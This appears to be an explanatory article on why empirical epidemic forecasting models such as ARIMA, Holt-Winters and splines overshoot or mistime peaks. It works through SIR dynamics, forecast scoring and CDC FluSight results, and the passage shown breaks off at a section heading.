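# Why Time-Series Forecasts of Epidemics Miss Peaks, and How the Shape of an Epidemic Is Built into Them

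## How epidemics rise and fall, and how forecasts of them are scored

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many people an infectious disease will infect, send to hospital or kill over the coming days or weeks, using the counts that health authorities have collected so far. Public health agencies use the forecasts to plan beds and staff and to warn the public. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a forecast each week of the influenza season. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, gives a likely range of 8,300 to 34,400 admissions for the week ending November 28, about two weeks later. The top of that range is about four times the bottom. CDC warns that such forecasts may not reliably predict rapid changes in trend.

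The peak is the rapid change that matters most to a hospital. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that many COVID-19 models poorly predicted the timing and height of peaks, when forecasts would have been most useful. Many of these models extend recent history forward and don't represent why an epidemic stops growing and starts to decline. The simplest explanation of that change needs only three short equations.

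### The SIR model and the peak

W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published the model in 1927, and epidemiologists still start from it. It splits a population into the susceptible (S), who can still catch the disease; the infected (I), who have it and can pass it on; and the removed (R), who have recovered with immunity or died. Each letter stands for a proportion of the population, so the three add up to 1. The equations give the speed at which people move from one group to the next:

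$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The transmission rate β measures how readily infected people infect others. The recovery rate γ measures how quickly they stop being infectious, so 1/γ is the average length of an infection. S and I appear as a product because a new infection requires contact between a susceptible person and an infected one.

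The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R_0: the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. Later in the epidemic the same case infects fewer, because some of the people it reaches have already had the disease. The reproduction number at time t, written R_t, is the average number of people infected by one case at that time, and in this model it is simply

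$$R_t = R_0 \, S(t)$$

*Infectious Disease Modeling*, a review that gives the same formula, cautions that R_t also changes with contact between people and with public health measures, and some peaks are due more to behaviour or season than to immunity.

The second equation becomes dI/dt = γ(R_t − 1)I. Since γ and I are both positive, the infected share grows while R_t is above 1, peaks when R_t equals 1, and shrinks afterwards. R_t reaches 1 when S has dropped to 1/R_0. This fall in S is called susceptible depletion, and it is enough to reverse an epidemic even if nobody changes their behaviour and no government acts.

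Take R_0 = 2, with practically everyone susceptible at first. The infected share peaks when S = 1/2. To find how high the peak is, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time, and integrate:

$$I = 1 - S + \frac{1}{R_0}\ln S$$

With S = 0.5 this comes to 1 − 0.5 − 0.347, or about 0.15, so 15% of the population is infected at once and another 35% has already had the disease. The epidemic ends when I returns to zero, which the same formula gives at S = 0.20. *The SIR model of an epidemic* (Faris, 2021) tabulates the result that 80% of people eventually catch the disease. This includes 30% of the population who catch it after the peak, because many infected people are still passing it on, each to fewer than one other person on average. With R_0 = 3, 30% of the population is infected at the peak and 94% eventually catch the disease.

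All this assumes a closed, evenly mixing population with fixed rates, and no real city meets those conditions. Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026) note in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics* that the condition S = 1/R_0 also depends on infectious periods being "memoryless", meaning that a person's chance of recovering today does not depend on how long they have been ill. With more realistic infectious periods, the condition generally does not hold, though the depletion of susceptible people still causes the epidemic to decline.

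### New infections, prevalence and hospital admissions

The I in the equations is prevalence, the share of people infected at a given moment. Incidence is the number of new infections per day or week, which in the model is βSI. Incidence peaks first. S falls throughout the epidemic, so the product SI starts to shrink while I is still edging up. A formula in *Epidemics from the Eye of the Pathogen* (2021) gives the share of people already infected at that moment, and for R_0 = 2 it works out at about 36%. The whole course then looks like this:

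| Moment (R_0 = 2) | Still susceptible | Infected now | Infected so far | R_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | 2.0 |
| New infections peak | 64% | 14% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Prevalence peaks | 50% | 15% | 50% | 1.0 |
| End | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.4 |

The renewal equation explains why new infections can start falling while R_t is still 1.3. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) presents this equation as the usual basis for estimating R_t. The equation sets today's new infections equal to R_t times a weighted average of the infections of earlier days, with weights that reflect how long one case typically takes to produce the next. At the top of a wave, the earlier days had fewer infections than today, so R_t must still be above 1 to raise their average to today's level. R_t falls to 1 a little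 later. By the time prevalence peaks in the example, new infections are already about an eighth below their maximum.

Prevalence matters for hospitals because it measures how many people are ill at the same time. It is hard to observe because many infections are mild, testing varies and reports arrive late. Tverskoi and colleagues note that surveillance systems more naturally record incidence, but the case counts Milando and colleagues describe are incomplete and lag behind infections.

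Forecasters therefore usually predict a reliably reported count of new events. For influenza in the United States, this is now the weekly number of new hospital admissions with a laboratory-confirmed infection. Admissions follow incidence at a lower level and with a delay, because only a fraction of infected people enter hospital, and they do so some days after infection. Gibson and colleagues assume that admissions are proportional to new infections, which lets them apply the logic of the SIR model to hospital data. The assumption is reasonable over a few weeks, but less so when a new variant changes the share of infected people who need a hospital bed, or when reporting changes. Reporting is still a problem; for the latest week in CDC's November 2026 forecast, fewer than 80% of hospitals nationally had submitted complete data.

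### Empirical and mechanistic models

A mechanistic model forecasts an epidemic by representing how infection passes between people, using the SIR equations, for example, or a simulation of individuals. An empirical model extrapolates patterns in past data without representing transmission. Much of the literature calls empirical models "statistical". They range from a straight line through the last few weeks of data to a neural network.

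*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) describes the trade-off between mechanistic and empirical models. A mechanistic model can run on very little data and can forecast events that nobody has yet observed, including a peak in a new disease. Its forecasts suffer when its assumptions about transmission are wrong, and those assumptions are always somewhat wrong. An empirical model needs fewer such assumptions and copes better with oddities in the data, such as the dip in reported cases over a holiday, but the trends in its past data limit what it can forecast. Lauer and colleagues add that the distinction is often blurred in practice. Several of the methods for repairing forecasts at peaks have features of both kinds of model.

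*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that no type of model consistently beat the others across seasons. In CDC's influenza forecasting project for 2022–23, the models with the best and the worst overall scores were both mechanistic. Gibson and colleagues think that empirical models often do better in direct comparisons, but that mechanistic ones may do better at peaks because they include the depletion of susceptible people. If that is right, the obvious thing to try is adding depletion to an empirical model.

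### Forecast hubs and the baseline

Most of what we know about the accuracy of epidemic forecasts comes from forecast hubs, shared projects that collect, combine and score forecasts from many teams. CDC has supported an influenza hub, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub started in 2020 and had gathered over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to Gibson and colleagues. The purpose of a hub is to have every team forecast the same quantity, in the same format, before the outcome is known.

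Each forecast has an origin, the date on which the forecaster makes it, and a horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. Under the rules of CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* for the 2025–26 season, teams submit on a Wednesday and count the horizon from the following Saturday. A two-week forecast counted from Saturday, January 10, 2026 is therefore for the week ending January 24. The newest admissions data available at submission run only to January 3, so the forecaster is predicting three weeks past the last observation.

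Hubs ask for more than a single best guess. In the two seasons that *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) covers, teams gave 23 quantiles for each week and place. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. Two quantiles mark out an interval, so a forecaster gives the outcome an 80% chance of falling between the 10% and 90% quantiles. FluSight then combined the models' forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble, by taking the median of each quantile across teams. The November 2026 ensemble draws on 46 forecasts from 36 groups. Ensembles have a good record overall, but they too have trouble with rapid change.

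Hubs compare forecasts with the persistence baseline, a reference forecast that repeats the last observed value. If a state had 1,000 admissions last week, the central forecast is 1,000 for each of the next four weeks. FluSight's version adds intervals based on past week-to-week changes in admissions, counting each change once as a rise and once as a fall. Only 6 of 23 models beat this simple baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did the following season.

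### Mean absolute error and the weighted interval score

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between point forecasts and outcomes, whichever direction the gap runs:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{y}_i - y_i\right|$$

Here ŷ is the forecast, y the outcome and N the number of forecasts. Suppose admissions rose from 800 to 1,000 in the latest week, and a forecaster predicts that they will keep rising by 200 a week, but the epidemic peaks one week later.

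| Weeks ahead | Outcome | Trend forecast | Error | Persistence baseline | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 600 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 |

The trend forecast has an MAE of 625 admissions and the baseline one of 175.

MAE looks only at the central guess. A forecaster who gives 1,400 as certain and one who gives 1,400 with a wide margin of doubt get the same mark. The weighted interval score (WIS) takes the margin into account, and *EpiFlow (2026)*, a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, calls it the de facto standard in the field. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain its construction. For one interval from l to u, meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

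$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, l - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y - u)$$

The first term is the width. The other two are penalties for an outcome below or above the interval, and they are steeper the more confident the interval was supposed to be. The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

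The COVID-19 Forecast Hub uses 11 intervals, but one is enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the trend forecast of 1,400 for the second week of the example has an 80% interval from 1,100 to 1,700, so α is 0.2 and the width is 600. The outcome of 1,000 lies 100 below the interval, which adds a penalty of 10 × 100 = 1,000, so the interval score is 1,600. The WIS is (200 + 160)/1.5 = 240. A wider interval, from 900 to 1,900, would have contained the outcome and lowered the WIS to 200. If the outcome had been exactly 1,400, the narrow interval would have scored 40 and the wide one about 67. Lower scores are better, so widening the interval helps only when the extra uncertainty is warranted. If the forecast is 1,400 with no interval, the WIS equals the absolute error of 400.

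The score of 240 splits into 40 for the width and 200 for overprediction. At a peak, this split helps show whether a forecast was too high or merely vague. Bracher and colleagues also stress that the WIS is a "proper" score, meaning that forecasters cannot do better on average than by submitting what they really believe.

Hubs often report a relative WIS, which compares models on the forecasts they share and sets the baseline at 1. The FluSight ensemble scored 0.77 in 2022–23, roughly a quarter better than the persistence baseline. Both MAE and WIS are in units of admissions, so a 20% error counts ten times as much at 10,000 admissions as at 1,000. Weeks near a peak therefore dominate a season's average, unless the evaluators score on a logarithmic scale.

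### Three ways to miss a peak

A forecast can miss an epidemic's peak by getting its height or its timing wrong. It might predict 15,000 admissions in the busiest week when there are 10,000, or predict the wrong week. FluSight teams can submit one forecast of the season's highest weekly count and another of the week in which it will occur. CDC's *Forecast Targets*, written for the 2015–16 season, gives practical reasons for forecasting both: hospitals need to know how large a surge to prepare for and when to have staff in place.

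A forecast can predict a peak's height well and its timing badly, or the reverse, and weekly scores may hide this. Suppose admissions over five weeks run 400, 700, 1,000, 700, 400, and a forecaster predicts 200, 400, 700, 1,000, 700. The forecast gets the peak's height exactly right but places it one week late. Its mean absolute error (MAE) is 280. A flat line at 700 has no peak but scores better, with an MAE of 180. An administrator planning for a surge might well prefer the forecast with the late peak.

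The third kind of miss is a forecast that keeps rising after the epidemic has started to decline. It can occur in ordinary forecasts for the next few weeks, even if a team never predicts the peak's week or height. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* describes a wider pattern in which most ensembles tend to forecast too low when admissions are rising steeply and too high when they are falling steeply, particularly when the models' predictions of the peak's timing differ.

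The persistence baseline is also too high after a peak, but only by as much as admissions have fallen since the forecast origin. In the MAE example, that was 400 by the fourth week. The trend forecast was too high by 1,200 that week because it had also added 800 admissions of growth.

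## How ARIMA, Holt-Winters and spline forecasts carry a trend past its turning point

Gibson and colleagues set out to correct three empirical models, ARIMA, Holt-Winters and splines. All three are more elaborate than a forecast that repeats the latest weekly rise, but near a peak many versions of them behave much like it. Gibson and colleagues report that empirical forecasts "consistently overpredicted outbreak peaks" through several waves of COVID-19. The error follows from the formulas, as a small invented series can show.

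Suppose a city's weekly influenza admissions run as follows, and a forecaster at the end of week 6 has to predict weeks 7 to 10.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 100 | 150 | 220 | 310 | 410 | 500 | 550 | 540 | 480 | 390 |
| Change | | +50 | +70 | +90 | +100 | +90 | +50 | −10 | −60 | −90 |
| Growth rate | | 50% | 47% | 41% | 32% | 22% | 10% | −2% | −11% | −19% |

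Counted in admissions, growth was still speeding up until week 5. In percentage terms it had been slowing from the start.

### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The only input is the series of past counts. A forecaster, or more often a computer, picks three whole numbers and writes the model as ARIMA(p, d, q). The middle number, d, is how many times to difference the series, which means replacing each count with its change from the week before. If w is the series after differencing, the model is

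$$w_t = k + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + e_t + \psi_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \psi_q e_{t-q}$$

Here k is an optional constant, and e is the part of each week's value that the model did not predict. The formula uses p earlier values and q earlier errors. To forecast, the software sets future errors to zero, computes next week's w, treats the result as an observed value, and repeats the calculation for the following week. It then adds the predicted changes to the last count. After q weeks, the formula no longer includes past errors, and each new forecast depends on the last few values and on earlier forecasts.

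The order of differencing largely decides where this process ends up. A blog post, Research tips' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, sets out the cases. With d = 1 and no constant, forecasts settle at a fixed level. With d = 2 and no constant, they follow a straight line whose slope comes from the last few observations. A constant with d = 1 also gives a straight line, but its slope is the average change over the whole series. Here is what that means for the example:

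| Model | Forecast for weeks 7–10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,1,0) | 500, 500, 500, 500 | flat at 500 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), φ = 0.8 | 572, 630, 676, 713 | levels off at 860 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) with constant | 580, 660, 740, 820 | rises by 80 a week |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 590, 680, 770, 860 | rises by 90 a week |

ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant has the same central forecast as the persistence baseline. ARIMA(1,1,0) makes each change 0.8 times the one before, so the last rise of 90 leads to rises of 72, 57.6, 46.1 and 36.9. These add up to 360 if they go on forever, hence the ceiling of 860. ARIMA(0,2,0) assumes that the change itself stays the same:

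$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T + h\,(y_T - y_{T-1})$$

where T is the last observed week and h the number of weeks ahead.

The coefficient of 0.8 is an assumption. A least-squares estimate from the six observed counts is about 1.09, which would make the rises keep growing without limit. ARIMA software normally rules out values above 1, but during the growth phase it tends to estimate a coefficient close to that limit or to difference the data a second time. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) uses ARIMA(1,1,0) as one of its base models because a short run of data can support only about one coefficient.

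An undifferenced model (d = 0) does forecast a decline. If it includes a constant, its forecasts drift back to the average of the series, which is 282 after six weeks. If it closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week, it forecasts 478, 459, 441 and 425. These forecasts look quite good, but the model predicts a fall whenever counts are above average, so it would have been wrong through most of the climb. A week earlier, the same rule would have forecast a fall from 410 to 393, when admissions rose to 500. Undifferenced models with two or more lagged terms can also produce waves that die away, but estimating those waves reliably takes data from several earlier waves of similar length.

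An ARIMA model with a constant and d = 2 forecasts a quadratic curve. Research tips calls such a trend "particularly dangerous", and auto.arima, the automatic function that Gibson and colleagues used, never includes one. In week 3 of the example, a quadratic would have forecast 310, 420, 550 and 700, which is exactly right for the next week and 150 too high three weeks later.

### Holt-Winters and the damped trend

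Holt-Winters is a form of exponential smoothing, in which older observations count for less and less. Charles Holt's method of 1957 tracks a level L, roughly where the series is now, and a trend T, roughly how much it changes per week. Peter Winters added a seasonal component in 1960, as the textbook chapter *7.3 Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* recounts. Writing C for the seasonal component and m for the number of weeks in a year, the additive version updates all three whenever a new count arrives:

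$$L_t = a\,(y_t - C_{t-m}) + (1-a)(L_{t-1} + T_{t-1})$$
$$T_t = b\,(L_t - L_{t-1}) + (1-b)\,T_{t-1}$$
$$C_t = c\,(y_t - L_t) + (1-c)\,C_{t-m}$$

The weights a, b and c lie between 0 and 1. A high weight makes the estimate follow the newest data closely, while a low weight keeps it near its old value. The forecast for up to a year ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = L_T + h\,T_T + C_{T+h-m}$$

where the subscript T again marks the last observed week. A multiplicative version multiplies by the seasonal component instead of adding it.

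Without the seasonal term, the forecast is a straight line that starts at the current level and continues at the current slope for any number of weeks ahead. If the smoothing parameters a and b are both 1, the level is 500, the trend is 90, and the forecasts are 590, 680, 770 and 860. If both are 0.5 and the trend starts at the first observed rise of 50, the forecasts are slightly lower, at 571, 661, 750 and 840, but they still follow a straight line.

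Forecasters in business had noticed this habit long before COVID-19. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, began from the finding that linear trends typically overshot at long horizons, and added a damping parameter φ that shrinks the trend a little more with every step:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = L_T + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,T_T$$

The damped forecast is Holt's straight line when φ = 1 and flat when φ = 0. For values in between, it levels off at L + Tφ/(1 − φ). In the example with φ = 0.8, that is 500 + 90 × 4 = 860, and the forecast is identical to the one from ARIMA(1,1,0). Gardner and McKenzie show that the damped method is an ARIMA(1,1,0) when it puts full weight on the newest data, and that Holt's undamped method is a kind of ARIMA(0,2,2).

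They tested damping on 1,001 series of sales, economic and population figures. Eighteen steps ahead, it cut the average percentage error from 24.8% to 21.7%. One step ahead, it made almost no difference (8.3% against 8.7%). An epidemic is a harder case because the software chooses φ by how well it predicts past data, and a strong, steady trend leads it to a value near 1, which means little damping. In a subset of 111 series, the fitted model damped the trend in only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends, but in more than 70% of the erratic quarterly and monthly ones. An epidemic in its growth phase has a strong trend, so a fitted model is likely to damp it least just before the peak. With φ = 0.95, the ceiling in the example rises from 860 to 2,210.

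Fixing φ at a low value can also make forecasts worse while an epidemic is still growing fast. In week 3, with 220 admissions, the straight line gives 290, 360, 430 and 500 for the next four weeks, with an MAE of about 48 admissions. Damping by 0.8 raises the MAE to 108. No value of φ between 0 and 1 can make the forecast turn down. A φ of about 0.36 would put the ceiling at 550, the true peak, but the forecast would approach 550 and stay there while admissions fell to 390.

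### Splines

A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. Unlike ARIMA and Holt-Winters, it treats the counts as points on a graph, with time along the bottom. Smoothing software looks for the curve f that minimises

$$\sum_{t}\big(y_t - f(t)\big)^2 + \lambda \int f''(t)^2\,dt$$

The sum is the cost of missing the data and the integral is the cost of bending. A larger λ gives a smoother curve. After the last observation there are no more data to fit, so bending brings a cost and no benefit. The cheapest continuation is a straight line at whatever slope the curve has at the end:

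$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = f(T) + h\,f'(T)$$

From the Bottom of the Heap's *Extrapolating with B splines and GAMs* shows how the penalty on a spline affects its extrapolation, using mgcv, the package that Gibson and colleagues used for their spline model. With the usual penalty on bending, the curve continues past the end of the data in a straight line, but it flattens out if the penalty is on slope instead.

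A cubic spline that passes through all six counts of the example ends with a slope of about 87 admissions a week and gives forecasts of 587, 674, 761 and 848. If λ is so large that the spline becomes an ordinary regression line, the forecasts are 569, 651, 733 and 815. Adjusting λ does little to bring the forecasts near the outcome. Hyndman, King and colleagues (2002) explain in *Local Linear Forecasts Using Cubic Smoothing Splines* that the method resembles the others because a cubic smoothing spline is a special case of ARIMA(0,2,2).

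The spline through the example data is already bending downwards at week 5, where its slope is falling by about 19 admissions a week each week. But the bend fades to zero at week 6, and the forecast continues from there in a straight line. A cubic curve through the last four counts continues the bend and gives 560, 570, 510 and 360 admissions for weeks 7 to 10, which is very close to what happened. If the hospital had reported 490 admissions in week 6 instead of 500, the same calculation would give 520, 470, 310 and 10. This 2% change in one count lowers the week 10 forecast by 350 admissions, while the forecast that repeats the last increase drops by only 50. Surveillance counts often change by more than 2% after they are first published, so straight-line extrapolation is a sensible default even though it misses the peak.

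Forecasters also have to decide how much uncertainty to put around the line. The package's manual page, R Documentation's *Penalized B-splines in GAMs*, explains that if the penalty on bending covers only the observed weeks, the intervals beyond them become very wide. Extending the penalty to the whole time axis implies too much certainty about the curve's shape. The manual recommends covering only the observed and forecast weeks. This can make the intervals reflect the uncertainty better, which improves the WIS, but the median still follows the line.

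Health agencies use splines to forecast epidemics. Mellor, Christie and colleagues (2023) built the UK Health Security Agency's model for the 2022–23 season from splines over time and place, with weekly cycles and links between neighbouring areas (*Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models*).

### The growth rate that never crosses zero

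The forecasts imply very different growth rates, which the table gives in brackets. The last column repeats the latest percentage growth instead of the latest rise.

| Week | Outcome | Last increase repeated | Damped by 0.8 | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 550 (+10%) | 590 (+18%) | 572 (+14%) | 610 (+22%) |
| 8 | 540 (−2%) | 680 (+15%) | 630 (+10%) | 744 (+22%) |
| 9 | 480 (−11%) | 770 (+13%) | 676 (+7%) | 907 (+22%) |
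| 10 | 390 (−19%) | 860 (+12%) | 713 (+5%) | 1,106 (+22%) |
| MAE | | 235 | 157 | 352 |

The persistence baseline, at 500 throughout, has an MAE of 55.

Straight-line and damped forecasts do slow down in percentage terms, because each week they add the same rise, or a smaller one, to a larger number. But a forecast that rises every week has a growth rate that can only approach zero, while an epidemic peaks because its growth rate falls below zero.

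The six observed weeks contain some information about that fall. Between weeks 5 and 6, the growth rate dropped by about 10 percentage points. If it keeps dropping by that amount every week, the forecasts are 558, 566, 515 and 416, with an MAE of 24. This forecast is accurate largely because the invented series is smooth. If the growth rate instead drops by about 7 points a week, the average since week 2, the forecasts are 575, 620, 626 and 588, and the peak comes two weeks late. Still, both forecasts turn downwards within the four weeks, which no ordinary straight-line or damped trend can do from week 6.

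### What a log transform does

Forecasters often fit a model to the logarithm of the counts, then convert the forecasts back. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) fits its automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta models (Theta is another simple trend method) to the logarithm of admissions plus one, so that no forecast falls below zero. The log scale also suits the early part of an epidemic, when each case infects a roughly constant number of others. Growth is then close to exponential, and exponential growth is a straight line on a log scale.

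Near a peak, a log transform makes the overshoot worse. A straight line on the log scale means constant percentage growth, so the model that forecast 860 for week 10 now forecasts 1,106. Damping by 0.8 on the log scale gives 586, 665, 737 and 799 for weeks 7 to 10, and the forecasts level off toward 1,106 instead of the 860 they would approach without the transform. The transform doesn't worsen forecasts from a model without a trend, because the logarithm of 500 converts back to 500. OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, from a standard forecasting textbook, leaves out methods with a multiplicative trend because they "tend to produce poor forecasts".

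The log scale works better earlier in the wave. From week 2 of the example, constant percentage growth gives 225, 338 and 506 for the next three weeks, and the actual counts are 220, 310 and 410. Repeating the last increase gives 200, 250 and 300, which is further off each week. The log scale also helps on the way down. After week 10, a line that falls by 90 a week goes below zero in the fifth week, whereas a constant percentage fall never does.

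According to the software documentation for *spline model*, simply converting a forecast back from the log scale gives the median, and an optional adjustment gives the mean. The mean is higher because errors that are symmetrical on the log scale extend further upwards than downwards on the original scale. If the errors on the log scale are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the adjustment adds about 8%, raising a forecast of 1,106 to roughly 1,200. The unadjusted forecast is better for a forecaster scored on MAE, because the median minimises absolute error.

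### Why forecasts lag after the turn

The overshoot does not end when admissions start to fall. Gardner and McKenzie rewrite Holt's equations in a form that makes the reason plain. If e is the error of the latest one-week forecast, then

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + T_{t-1} + a\,e_t, \qquad T_t = T_{t-1} + a b\,e_t$$

The trend changes only in response to forecast errors, and only by the fraction ab of each one. If both weights are 0.5, that fraction is a quarter, so a trend of +90 reaches zero only after the forecasts have been too high by a net total of 360.

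| Newest week | Newest count | Smoothed trend | Next week, smoothed | Next week, last change repeated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | +90 | 571 | 590 | 550 |
| 7 | 550 | +85 | 645 | 600 | 540 |
| 8 | 540 | +58 | 651 | 530 | 480 |
| 9 | 480 | +16 | 581 | 420 | 390 |

After two weeks of decline, the smoothed trend is still positive, and its forecast for week 10 is too high by 191. Repeating the last change reacts much faster but still lags, because when a decline is speeding up, the next fall is bigger than the last. Damping adds to the lag at this stage because it shrinks falls as well as rises. In the forecast made at week 9, it reduces the drop of 60 to 48, which gives 432.

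Higher weights reduce the delay, but they also make the forecast jump at every late report or holiday. Software that estimates the weights from past data may set them very low. *Epidemiological Characteristics and Incidence Trends of Hemorrhagic Fever With Renal Syndrome* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted Holt-Winters to 14 years of monthly cases from Shandong Province in China and obtained weights of 0.18 for the level, 0.12 for the trend and 0.05 for the season. With those weights, the trend changes by at most 12% of a month's forecast error. That suits a disease with a stable long-term course, but would be far too slow for a wave that rises and falls within ten weeks.

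### Seasonal terms

A seasonal term is the one standard part of ARIMA and Holt-Winters that can put a peak into the forecast in advance, because it copies the peak from earlier years. Seasonal ARIMA, or SARIMA, does this by seasonal differencing, which subtracts the count for the same week a year earlier. In the simplest model with one ordinary and one seasonal difference, the forecast adds last year's changes to this year's latest count:

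$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T + (y_{T+h-52} - y_{T-52})$$

If last winter's wave had the same counts on the same dates as the example, this forecast would be perfect. Suppose instead that this year's wave has the same counts but comes two weeks early. In the calendar week when admissions reach 500, last year's count was 310, followed by 410, 500, 550 and 540 over the next four weeks. The model adds last year's rises from 310 to this year's 500 and forecasts 600, 690, 740 and 730. The MAE is 200, not much better than the straight line's 235.

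Multiplicative seasonality does worse because it treats an early season as a large one. This year's 500 is 1.6 times last year's 310, so a multiplicative model whose level follows the newest count, with no further trend, scales up the rest of the season by the same ratio, to 661, 806, 887 and 871. Duan and colleagues note that multiplicative models are the more common choice for infectious diseases, since seasonal swings tend to grow with the size of an epidemic. That assumption is reasonable when the timing is regular, but it leads to errors like these when the timing shifts. A late season makes the forecasts too low. If this year's wave runs two weeks behind last year's, the additive model forecasts 440 and 350 for the next two weeks, but the actual counts are 550 and 540.

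Seasonal terms are therefore useful where cases rise at about the same time each year. In Shandong, 53% of cases of hemorrhagic fever with renal syndrome fell between October and December. People catch the disease from rodents, so its season depends more on rodents and farm work than on a chain of human infections. Duan and colleagues found that Holt-Winters had an average error of 6.4 cases a month in 2024, against 9.2 for SARIMA, though one test year is weak evidence. Even in Shandong the season may be shifting, since earlier work there found a spring peak as well as an autumn one. With a seasonal weight of 0.05, Holt-Winters would still retain about 60% of an old seasonal pattern after ten years.

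Influenza is less regular, but knowing that it is winter still helps to forecast it. The survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) reports that Ray and Reich's SARIMA model did better in the FluSight challenge with seasonal differencing than without it. Gibson and colleagues accept that SARIMA might beat their own correction where the seasonal drivers are simple, but they are more doubtful where the causes of a wave are complex or unpredictable, as was the case for much of the COVID-19 pandemic.

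A new data series may also be too short to contain a usable seasonal pattern. Gibson and colleagues' influenza admissions data start in March 2021 and their forecasts in January 2022, so the first forecasts had less than a year of data to draw on.

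## How large the errors at peaks are in practice

In the 2025–26 influenza season, the FluSight ensemble, a combined forecast, was too low for the United States during the steep rise before the peak and too high during the fall after it. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers forecasts of weekly hospital admissions in the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the country as a whole. Teams submitted forecasts from 53 models, and CDC scored the 39 models that supplied at least 75% of the forecasts. Over the whole season, the ensemble ranked 7th out of 39 and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the persistence baseline in all jurisdictions.

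National admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. A little over two weeks earlier, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) correctly forecast an increase but gave a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 for that week. Actual admissions were about 50% above the top of the range.

The ranges that CDC published in January, in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026*, and *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026*, came after the peak:

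| Forecast date | Newest data, week ending | Forecast for week ending | Likely range of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10 | December 6 | December 27 | 5,400–26,800 |
| January 7 | January 3 | January 24 | 18,100–64,300 |
| January 14 | January 10 | January 31 | 7,800–43,400 |

On January 7, eleven days after the peak week had ended, the top of the forecast range was still far above the peak. CDC called the trend stable or uncertain and warned that forecasts had become less accurate in recent weeks. A week later, the top of the range had fallen by a third and the bottom by more than half, though that forecast was for a later week. Forecasters had good reason to hesitate, because fewer than 80% of hospitals nationally had reported complete data for the newest week, and missing reports could have explained part of any apparent fall.

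### Earlier seasons in the United States

The 2022–23 influenza season also had a sharp peak. Weekly national admissions reached 26,600 in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* measures the ensemble's coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval, which should be 95% for 95% intervals. Over the whole season, coverage of these intervals was 86% one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. Coverage for one-week forecasts was lowest in late November, at 29%, and the lowest weekly figure for four-week forecasts was 15%. In the previous season, the lowest figures were 75% and 62%, respectively.

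*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that when cases were rising, as in the fall of 2020 and the summer of 2021, forecasts also generally had larger errors, and their prediction intervals contained the reported cases less often. The worst results came early in the Omicron wave. In the last set of ensemble forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% prediction intervals for most locations at every forecast horizon.

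In a forecasting challenge that the US armed forces ran in 2022–23, the ensembles overestimated the peak COVID-19 case rate among users of the military health system by 44% to 457%, according to *Predicting COVID-19 and Respiratory Illness*. For civilians, the errors ranged from 13% too low to 99% too high. Most of the ensembles put the peak two to six weeks late, and the gap between the forecast and actual peaks widened with the forecast horizon. Some forecasts were more accurate. For example, one ensemble's forecasts of the peaks in outpatient visits were between 0% and 16% too low.

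### Too low at first, then too high

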